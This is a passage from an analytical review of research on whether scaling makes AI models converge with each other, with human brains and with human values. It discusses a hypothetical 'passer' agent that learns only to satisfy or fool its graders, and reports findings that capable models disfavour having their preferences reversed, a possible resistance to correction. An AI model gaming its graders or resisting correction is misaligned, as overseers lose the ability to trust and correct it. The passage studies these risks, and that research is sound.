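This can reverse a trend, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose a small model's best real match has a CKA of 0.40 and the highest chance level in any of its layers is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.33. A larger model has a best match of 0.45, but one of its other layers has a chance level of 0.30, so its calibrated score is (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 0.21. The larger model scores lower despite its better match. If its matching layer had a chance level of only 0.10, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.39.

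Something like this seems to happen in real models. Shi and colleagues measured how consistently similarity to vision models rose with size within a family of language models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. The trend hardly changed for Pythia, from 0.93 to 0.89, where the real scores grew faster than the chance level. When they compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested.

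Gröger and colleagues were right to correct for having searched each network for its best match, since a high score somewhere in a large network can easily occur by chance. But their threshold tests whether the best match is better than chance, which is a poor way to track how similarity changes with model size, so global convergence remains an open question.

The evidence from Shi and colleagues is also limited. They used only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and any particular ordering of three models has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before looking for the best match, but it reversed again.

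More worryingly, even the direction of a trend can depend on how researchers handle a few extreme activity values. Huh and colleagues cut these values off before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the BLOOMZ family and compared layers halfway through the network, the trend in CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in the neighbour score, which researchers had treated as the secure result, fell from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth.

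### Coarse and fine agreement

The number of items compared also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 images are too few to show more than coarse agreement. If a collection contains only a handful of cars, a vision model and a language model will both place those cars nearest to one another, because no other items are as similar. In a much larger collection, a car's nearest neighbours in the vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbours in the language model might be cars whose captions mention the same make.

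They tested this by keeping k at 10 and adding more items to choose from. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The scores stayed stable when they compared models that had both learned from images, or both from text. They also repeated the original comparison with more recent language models and found that the trend levels off, with stronger language models no longer noticeably more similar to vision models. More detailed captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement either.

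Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to a change in what the score measures. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of items, but ten out of 15 million are less than the closest millionth. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that agreement stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. The two groups therefore agree that vision and language models share broad categories but differ on finer distinctions. They dispute whether this counts as convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the representations should be converging to.

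In Shi and colleagues' measurements, models whose training had more in common kept more of their agreement on fine distinctions. As the researchers increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, typical agreement between vision and language models fell from about 0.09 to below 0.01. It fell much more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point. One would expect this pattern if data and design matter at least as much as size.

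Objectives may well depend on fine distinctions. Two models could both group lies with other deception and reassurance with other kindness, but one might group a flattering half-truth with the lies and the other with the kindnesses. A coarse comparison would miss this difference, which could affect what the models tell people.

### What a shared arrangement represents

Even perfect agreement wouldn't settle what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, July 2026) applies an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to these results. Suppose that a state in someone's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine what that state represents. The natural reading seems to be that it represents dogs and that the response to the horse is a mistake. However, the state correlates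 even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that reading there was no mistake. It also correlates with the pattern of light that dogs produce.

Similarity scores have the same limitation, because they compare patterns of correlation. Two models might arrange a set of statements identically, with true ones at one end and false ones at the other. If educated people believe every true statement in the test set and none of the false ones, this arrangement would fit a representation of what is true and a representation of what educated people believe equally well.

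Landau and Keren prefer to solve this problem by looking at function. The theories they discuss hold that what a state represents depends on what it does for the system, including how later processing uses it. Some of these theories require a history of evolution, which AI systems lack, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning from feedback to play the same role. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what representations do in particular tasks and tracing which parts of a network use them. Their reasoning is close to the case for causal intervention.

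They mainly criticize the claim that models are discovering the structure of reality itself. They accept that Huh and colleagues can also be read more modestly, as saying that models come to share a statistical model of their data. The modest reading would be enough for the scale-based argument when it concerns facts about the world, but not when it concerns objectives, because whether a representation serves as an objective depends entirely on how the system uses it.

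### Images and captions are not goals

All these comparisons use items like photographs, captions and videos. A high score would show that two models group similar scenes together but, as with the helper and the passer, it wouldn't show either model's objectives.

Researchers could use descriptions of goals as the items instead, but this would only test whether the models have similar value concepts. To compare learned objectives, they would need to identify the internal states that steer each model's choices and check whether those states have similar effects.

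The three proposed causes of convergence also apply less easily to objectives. Training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions because all the tasks concern the same world, and a model that is wrong about the world will fail at some of them. This pushes every model towards the same facts, but towards the same objective only if training rewards them for the same thing. The other two causes, greater size and a preference for simplicity, would help each model find a good solution to its own task without making the tasks the same.

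There is some evidence that different training objectives can prevent representations from converging. Shi and colleagues trained small image networks on the same kind of data with two objectives, both of which reward a network for representing related images similarly. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks differed in which images they represented as neighbours, by a standard the team had set in advance. In a simplified mathematical model, the two objectives did lead to the same ordering of distances, but this took about 17 billion examples. Huh and colleagues also found that some vision models became less similar to language models after further training on the narrower task of classifying images. They restrict their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and accept that specialised systems might find their own shortcuts.

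Commercial language models do face fairly similar training objectives, because their developers all want helpful assistants and use many of the same methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like AI could have produced some of the convergence they measured. The three causes might well push these models towards similar learned objectives. But those objectives would be whatever earns the best scores from developers, and if graders everywhere can be fooled in the same ways, the models could all learn to fool them.

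## Whether larger models come closer to human brains and judgments

The four-step argument holds only if larger networks resemble people more closely, and not just one another. Researchers have looked for evidence of this mainly in brain recordings and people's judgments about photographs.

### Predicting a brain from a network

Most comparisons with the brain use an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a network's internal activity. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, built theirs as follows:

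1. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The scanner took a reading every two seconds from each of many small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels.
2. A language model processed the transcripts while the researchers recorded the activity in one of its layers.
3. For each voxel, they found the weighted sum of the layer's values that best predicted the readings. They used the values from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier, because blood flow lags behind brain activity.
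4. They applied the same weights to stories they had held back, and scored each voxel by the correlation between the predicted and actual readings.

Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the same person's readings differ each time they hear a story. The noise ceiling is the best score that the data allow. If researchers average the readings from N hearings, the ceiling is

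CC_max = 1 / √(1 + NP / (N · SP)),

where SP is the variation that an ideal model could predict and NP is the remaining variation, or noise. Suppose the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. The ceiling is then 0.30 for a single hearing and 0.71 for the average of ten. A model that scores 0.35 on that average has reached about half of what is possible.

It seems too strong to say, as Antonello and colleagues do, that a network which predicts the brain accurately must use similar representations, because the weighted sum can ignore any of the network's values that don't help. A network that contained everything a brain region computes could score perfectly even if it also contained a great deal that no brain does. An encoding model is in effect a probe with brain activity as its target, so a good score is closer to decoding, the weakest grade of evidence, than to showing that the network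 and the brain work alike.

### Does the fit to the brain keep improving with size?

Antonello and colleagues compared six language models from Meta's OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose by about 15% from the smallest model to the one with 30 billion parameters, which would turn a score of 0.20 into 0.23. Most earlier studies had used models about the size of GPT-2, so this was evidence that the fit keeps improving well beyond that size. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) found the same trend in 28 language models. It also found that the left hemisphere's lead over the right in prediction accuracy grew with model size, which is encouraging because most people process language mainly on the left.

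The OPT models stopped improving at about 30 billion parameters, possibly because the next larger model had more predictors than there were brain readings to fit their weights. A layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has 9,216 values, which at four time delays makes 36,864 predictors, but there were only about 33,000 readings per voxel. The 30-billion-parameter model had 28,672 predictors, just below that limit. More brain data helped far more than a bigger network did. Ten times as many stories raised the smallest model's score by 122%.

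Large models can also score better just because they are wider. When there are enough readings, a weighted sum of more values is more likely to include something useful, even if the network as a whole is no more brain-like. Lin, Zhu and Schuler tried to remove this advantage by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. The benefit of size then shrank, and in some comparisons it reversed.

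López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, discuss that result in a review of 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025. They conclude that the evidence generally supports a better fit for larger and more capable models, though size doesn't fully explain it. However, they judge qualitatively whether each study agrees with the hypothesis and don't combine effect sizes. If several studies find a benefit from size but all give larger models more predictors, they are less persuasive than one study that controls for width.

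In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) controlled for width in another way, by taking only 128 values from each model. They chose the values that best distinguished sentences from a control condition, much as neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas. The eight models, all from the Pythia family, had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, so the larger ones didn't also have more training data. The researchers used the selected values to predict five sets of brain recordings, most of them from just five people. The average fit declined from 1 billion parameters to 6.9 billion.

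Taking the same number of values from each model could understate the fit of large models, which may spread similar information over more values. But AlKhamissi and colleagues found that taking more values barely changed the ranking, so this is less likely to explain the decline. The average also combines very uneven results. Late in its training, a model from another family scored 1.05 on one dataset and 0.05 on another, as a share of the estimated ceiling. Scores can exceed 1 because the researchers estimated the ceiling from how well other people's brain activity predicted each person's. I am therefore cautious about the decline itself, but the study doesn't support the idea that size alone improves the fit.

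Later work also finds a plateau. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) tested three families of language models against brain recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000 on the normalised scale, compared with 0.07 between the 3-billion and 1.5-billion models.

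This plateau comes at a tenth of the model size of the 2023 one, but the later study had only 3,737 readings to fit its weights. Even OPT-1.3B, with 2,048 values in a layer, would supply more than twice as many predictors as there were readings. So the two studies don't establish the size at which language models stop becoming more brain-like, though they do show that the gains are small or absent over the range of sizes in which models improve most at other things.

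### What improves the fit besides size

Changes during training suggest that the score may reflect knowledge of grammar more than knowledge of the world or reasoning. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' models, the fit rose sharply after about 128 million tokens (words or parts of words), peaked at around 8 billion and then stayed roughly level until training ended at 300 billion. Knowledge of grammar followed a similar course, while knowledge of the world and reasoning kept improving long after the fit had levelled off. Networks with random parameters achieved about half the fit of trained ones, mainly because their design combines information from several words.

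The kind of text a model is trained on also matters. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared LLaMA-2-7B with Baichuan2-7B, a model of matching design trained mostly on Chinese. Baichuan2 reversed the usual advantage for English, fitting the brains of Chinese speakers best and those of English speakers worst. Size can't explain this, since both models have about 7 billion parameters. A close fit also doesn't require an enormous amount of text. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words, a quantity a child might plausibly encounter, came close to the best fit achieved by models trained on billions of words.

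These results favour Cannell's emphasis on shared data over the idea that scale drives any learner towards the brain's solution. But it isn't clear how much of a model's understanding the brain score captures. Oota and colleagues compressed models by storing their parameters less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. The compressed models lost information about grammar and about how sentences connect, but their fit to the brain usually barely changed.

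*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) instead trained models to fit the brain less well. These models then did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that had kept their fit. Both results can be right if the fit depends on something necessary but not sufficient for using language well.

Nearly all these models had undergone only pretraining, so the scaling results can't show whether the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in capability makes models more or less like brains. Studies disagree about the effect of instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, one study of 25 models found that instruction tuning improved the fit by an average of 6%, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

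### Larger vision models and human judgments

Comparing a network with people's judgments can be a stricter test than an encoding model, because it can be done without adjusting the network's values to fit. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used an odd-one-out test, in which people see three photographs, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and pick the one least like the others. The network's answer is the photograph left after removing the two it represents most similarly.

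The dataset contained 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. Many questions, such as one about a knife, a table and a candelabra, are ambiguous, so people often disagree. Answers to repeated questions showed that even the best possible system could match an individual's answer only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Model size and design had essentially no effect on agreement with people. Across all the networks, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, was almost unrelated to this agreement (correlation 0.099). The training objective mattered much more. Networks with the same design but different objectives differed substantially, while different designs trained on the same objective scored about the same. Networks that had learned from larger and more varied collections of images, or from images with text, also did better. When larger models are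 also trained on such data, improvements that come from the data can be mistaken for effects of size.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, separated these factors by training more than 600 vision networks themselves. They compared the networks with electrode recordings from monkeys, covering four areas of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They also tested whether the networks confused the same objects as people did. With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, they fitted these curves:

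- **Behaviour:** score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)
- **Brain activity:** score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

According to these formulas, increasing compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the behavioural score from about 0.19 to 0.39, but the brain score only from 0.35 to 0.42. With further increases, the behavioural score approaches 1, while the brain score stays below 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling current methods might be enough to match how people recognise objects, but won't produce better models of the brain areas involved.

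The hopeful half of that conclusion depends on a curve that rises extremely slowly. A behavioural score of 0.9 would take around 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network. The estimate is rough because a small change in the exponent alters it enormously, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Adding data also helped more than adding parameters. Their results suggest that the best way to improve the overall match with ten times the compute is to use about five times as many training examples and a network twice as large. The content of the data also mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match.

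Agreement with people rose with accuracy in this study but not in the odd-one-out test, probably because the two tests measure different things. Confusing a dog with a wolf is a mistake on the task the networks learned, so a network that classifies more accurately will avoid more of the mistakes that people avoid. But deciding whether a knife belongs with a table or a candelabra depends on which kinds of likeness matter, and training on category labels doesn't determine which ones do.

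Networks can also give the same answers as people for different reasons. A network might, for instance, recognise a bird from the branches around it, while a person looks at its beak. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) examined which parts of an image 84 networks relied on and how they used them, and found that the more accurate networks had less human-like strategies. The paper compared visual strategies, not brain activity, but it adds to the evidence that better performance needn't come from more human-like processing.

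### What a levelled-off brain score can hide

In most later vision studies, larger models fit the brain little better than smaller ones. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) compares three sizes of the EfficientNet network, among other models, with the human visual cortex. The proportion of variation they explained was 0.18, 0.19 and 0.17, from smallest to largest.

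But researchers now have more reason to doubt that a single score can rank networks. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), very different vision models matched the human visual cortex about equally well. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) used recordings from eight people who saw the same photographs to examine which aspects of the brain's response a network predicts. In some cases, a trained network and one with random parameters had similar overall scores but predicted different aspects. Scores could therefore plateau while networks become more human-like in one respect and less so in another, and two networks with similar scores could have little in common.

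Changes in training objective and design can still affect how closely a model matches human brains and judgments. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) found that a model's internal activity matched the cortex better when the model was generating the next part of a video than when it was reconstructing the part it had seen, mainly in the higher visual areas. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) gave a network early layers modelled on the brain's first two visual areas. The network's choices and errors were substantially more human-like than those of comparison networks with the same architecture.

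### Training networks towards human judgments

Developers can also make a network more human-like by showing it what people think. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this by learning a matrix W, which reweights and combines the values in each image's representation x. The similarity of images i and j becomes S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j), and the probability of pairing images a and b out of three is

exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

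If the cat and dog have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, the probability of pairing the cat with the dog, and so choosing the candelabra as the odd one out, is about 0.79. Training adjusts W to give high probabilities to the pairs that people chose.

This substantially improved agreement on new photographs and on two other sets of judgments, in which people arranged images on a screen by similarity. So the networks already held much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently. They represented food and animals well, but were much weaker on whether an object had to do with sport or royalty, which depends more on its social role than on its appearance.

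Adjusting a network this way could spoil other things it had learned. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a later method from Muttenthaler's group that also preserves which images the original network placed close together. The adjusted network was closer to human judgments and performed better on several vision tasks. The "harmonizer", a training method in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, also made networks more accurate and their visual strategies more like those of humans. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that one small network became much more human-like with only a minimal gain in accuracy.

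This is encouraging for anyone who wants networks to share human concepts, but it weakens the claim that scale alone produces the resemblance. The networks could have learned a more human-like solution that was at least as accurate, but ordinary training hadn't found it. Differences in weights also matter for objectives, as with the agents that put weights of 0.5 and 0.55 on satisfying the grader.

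### Where scale helps

Scale seems to make a network more like people while the network is still approaching human ability at something its training rewards. Very small language models match human brain activity poorly, and the match improves as they learn grammar. As vision networks learn to recognise objects, they start to confuse the same objects that people do. Similarity on matters that training doesn't reward, such as which photographs belong together or which part of an image to look at, depends much more on the data and the training objective than on scale.

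Readers slow down at words they didn't expect, so AlKhamissi and colleagues used the reading times of 180 people to test whether models had trouble predicting the same words. Early in training, models that matched the reading times better also fitted brain data better. This relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens, and in the larger models it later reversed. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the models had become better than people at predicting the next word and had begun to rely on statistical patterns that people don't use.

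This account doesn't fully explain why the match with monkeys' visual areas levelled off well short of a perfect score. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap comes from the networks and how much from the method of comparison. But if this account is broadly right, pretraining should improve models' value concepts as long as those concepts help predict text, without necessarily making the models' objectives more human.

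Almost none of the data concern valuation or motivation. The language areas that AlKhamissi and colleagues studied are quite specialised, and people with damage confined to them lose language but can still reason and work out what others are thinking. The visual areas in the other studies mainly recognise objects. Antonello and colleagues could predict activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, which has a role in planning and decisions, but their participants only listened to stories and made no choices.

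López-Cardona and colleagues include one study with brain recordings related to moral judgment. In that study, Meek and colleagues trained language models either on examples of moral reasoning or directly on the recordings, and neither method consistently improved the models' fit to the brain. The models were relatively small ones from the BERT family, so we can't tell from this result whether larger ones would do better.

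## Whether models hold values organised like human values

Brain recordings offer little evidence about valuation, so researchers mostly study models' values by prompting them to judge situations or choose between them. The answers suggest that larger models contain more information about what people care about. It is much harder to tell whether the models also have preferences of their own, organised like human preferences.

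### Knowledge of wellbeing

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, one group looked for a representation of human wellbeing in language models' embeddings, the lists of numbers models use to encode pieces of text. They used ETHICS, a set of short moral questions with answers based on simple ethical theories. Its utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant for the person involved. The largest models generally did best, though they found no clear formula relating performance to size.

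One critic objected that this is a very crude picture of human values, and that success on it matters about as much as predicting what people will watch on Netflix. That seems a little harsh, since pleasantness is part of what people want from life. The critic's stronger objection is that nobody expected capable models to remain ignorant of what people want, and the difficulty is getting a model to care. Decoding a moral label shows only that a model has the value concept. The group also asked whether this knowledge was robust enough to serve as a training target, which is roughly the use Wentworth had in mind, but their results don't show whether it is.

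### Forced choices and fitted utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied models' own preferences. They described two outcomes to a model and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They tested 23 models and usually asked each question ten times with the options in each order, because a model may favour one letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

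A model's answers vary, so they fitted a random-utility model, which treats the value of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Take these invented values:

| Outcome | Mean μ | Spread σ |
|---|---|---|
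| Global poverty falls by 10% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| You receive $10 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first two means differ by 1, and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty over the kayak in Φ(1), or 84%, of trials. It should choose the kayak over the $10 in 67% of trials, and the fall in poverty over the $10 in 93%. If it usually chose the $10 over the fall in poverty, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities could fit them.

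Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. More capable models also chose more decisively, and utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted more of the remaining ones.

The researchers also tested whether the models' utilities followed decision theory. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. More capable models came closer to this rule, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. They also tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers described an unrealistic world, for example one in which working hard made a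 promotion less likely.

These trends don't isolate the effect of scale. Mazeika and colleagues mostly plot them against scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The higher-scoring models often had more parameters, but they had also generally been trained on more text and with newer post-training methods. All of them were chat models already trained to act as assistants, so the growing coherence could come from size, training data or post-training.

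### Whether a fitted utility shows an internal one

A utility function can describe an agent's choices without helping to produce them. The passer, the imagined agent that wants only to satisfy its grader, could answer every question the way graders like. If the graders' tastes were consistent, a utility function would fit its answers very well, but that function would describe the graders' preferences, not the passer's.

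Mazeika and colleagues therefore also recorded a model's internal activity while it read a single outcome, and trained a linear probe on that activity to predict the outcome's utility. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the model's answers. This is more informative than the wellbeing result because the probe predicts the model's own choices rather than the human labels in ETHICS. It also suggests that a model represents something like an outcome's value before it sees the alternative.

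But the probes in *Utility Engineering* only decode the model's activity, which might represent how cheerful the text sounds or how much people would approve of the outcome. Either would predict many of the model's choices. Showing that the decoded pattern is an evaluative signal would take a causal intervention.

### Human and unhuman preferences

Some of the models' preferences look similar to people's. When Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to five years later, the more capable models increasingly discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose a sum loses half its value when someone has to wait ten months. With exponential discounting, it loses half again every ten months, leaving 1/64 of its original value after five years. With hyperbolic discounting, the fraction left after n months is 1/(1 + n/10), which is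 1/7 after five years. The trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent discount curve, because the main analysis excluded the rest.

More capable models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. The researchers present this as a safety concern because it could make a model less likely to accept correction. But most people would also dislike having their deepest values reversed, so a preference can be human-like and still be unwelcome in an AI.

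The best-known results concern how models value human lives. For each country or group, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a · ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives, then calculated how many lives in one group the model treated as equal to one in another. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

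These ratios magnify small differences. If two groups have the same a, the ratio is exp((b₂ − b₁) / a). With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 in b gives a ratio of 10, and half that gap gives about 3. Mazeika and colleagues report no such ratios for people. People often favour some lives over others, but usually the lives of those close to them, and it's hard to see whose attachments GPT-4o's ranking would reflect.

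### Do the preferences survive a change of question?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed much the same in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and after long stretches of unrelated code. They also found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 result.

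In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. The first had four answers, each favouring one side or the other, and the second had five, including "No preference". GPT-4o's answers on the first scale produced a ranking of countries. On the second, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

The two results may not conflict. Averaging over both orders would give an even result on the forced scale for a model with no tendency at all, so something must produce the ranking. It could be a real but weak preference that GPT-4o overrides when it can give an answer its developers would approve of, or a set of associations with country names that matters only when nothing else decides the answer. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than recalculating the exchange rates. Still, their result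 makes it difficult to treat a ratio of ten to one as GPT-4o's real valuation of lives.

In other tests, they compared the effect of wording with differences between human cultures. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. The average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

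Context can also change how a model ranks particular outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, presented 50 outcomes to five models as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, but in none of them when asked the bare questions.

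Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times the rate in another. They calculated each rate as a simple ratio of two utilities, which becomes unstable when either is close to zero, so the figure can't be compared directly with the ratios in *Utility Engineering*. A model writing a Reddit post may also choose what it expects Reddit users to prefer. Claude, probably the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive. This fits poorly with the idea that scale gives a model one settled set of values.

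In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers a nature reserve to a concert hall, for example, it should also prefer a better-protected reserve to the same hall. They took 100 outcomes, prepared seven versions of each from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. Sixteen model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average, although the configurations that were also tested on ordering the versions did so correctly about 97% of the time.

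The pass rate didn't rise consistently with model size. In the GPT-5.4 family it was 25% for the smallest model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%. The researchers suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may have made them more coherent, which would hide any benefit from size.

The test is strict, because a single dip among six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a model that got 92% of them right would pass only about 61% of the time. A model can also pass without responding to the improvements, for instance by rejecting every version. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80%, but its choices showed a reliable trend in only 58% of comparisons. It had also drafted the seven versions, which may have given it an advantage, and another language model, GPT-5.5,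 did much of the checking. So *Incoherent Values?* is good evidence that models' preferences are inconsistent in detail, but it doesn't overturn the finding that they are broadly ordered.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences extend beyond choosing "A" or "B", although naming a painting has no consequences for the model.

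Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their work. They first repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so that part of *Utility Engineering* replicates well. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

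The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests they took some account of the consequences.

The experiment can't show that the preferences never motivate a model. The models may do good work for any acceptable cause, just as a surgeon can care a great deal about which patients survive and still operate equally carefully on all of them. Most of the outcomes involved saving lives, so even a low-ranked one was usually worth funding. But among these studies the experiment comes closest to testing persistence, the strongest grade of evidence, and it found no sign that a preference measured in one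 setting guides behaviour in another.

### The circle of human values

People disagree about which values matter most, but the way their values relate to each other is more widely shared. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, someone who prizes independence usually also likes novelty and cares less about conformity. Researchers have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries, which makes it a useful standard for judging claims about how values are organised, because nobody has to choose one culture to represent all humans.

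Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested six language models in this way:

1. The model rates how much it resembles 57 fictional people, each described by what is important to them. Three descriptions correspond to each of 19 values.
2. The researchers average the three ratings for each value and subtract the model's overall average, which corrects for a habit of giving high ratings.
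3. They repeat the questionnaire 300 times for each type of prompt and calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates.
4. They place the values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together, and compare it with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

With the ordinary instructions, the answers didn't resemble those of a human population. They came much closer when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The correlations between values then followed Schwartz's circle, and their overall ranking was also close to the human one.

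The failure with ordinary instructions isn't very surprising, because the circle describes differences between people. One person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times wouldn't reproduce it either, since most of the variation would be noise. The success with the other prompts shows that a model told about one priority can infer what else such a person is likely to value. A novelist can do the same for a character whose values are entirely different from the novelist's own. So the result is good evidence that the model arranges value concepts in a human-like way, which corresponds to the similarity grade, but it is weak evidence of what the model values when it isn't playing a persona (a character it has learned from text).

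Another test is to treat each model as one individual and compare how their values vary. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value dimensions from models' responses and compared them with Schwartz's values. Models that scored high on risk-taking also scored high on self-direction (a correlation of 0.60) and stimulation (0.58), but low on security (−0.78) and conformity (−0.72). This matches one of the main oppositions in Schwartz's circle of human values. Rationality, another of the five dimensions, had no correlation above 0.5 with any of Schwartz's values, so his scheme seems to cover only part of how models differ.

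Evidence from inside models is also mixed. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found a direction in a model's activity for each value. Values from the same part of the circle tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposed values, including security and self-direction. The study concludes that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with ours. A milder explanation is that opposed values are often discussed together, much as "hot" and "cold" are, and that the model represents their shared topic more strongly than the opposition between them.

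It is unclear whether larger models match the circle better. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that larger models within a family distinguished more sharply between values, while smaller ones gave all values similar scores. These sharper distinctions could make a model's value profile either more or less like a human one.

### Whose values?

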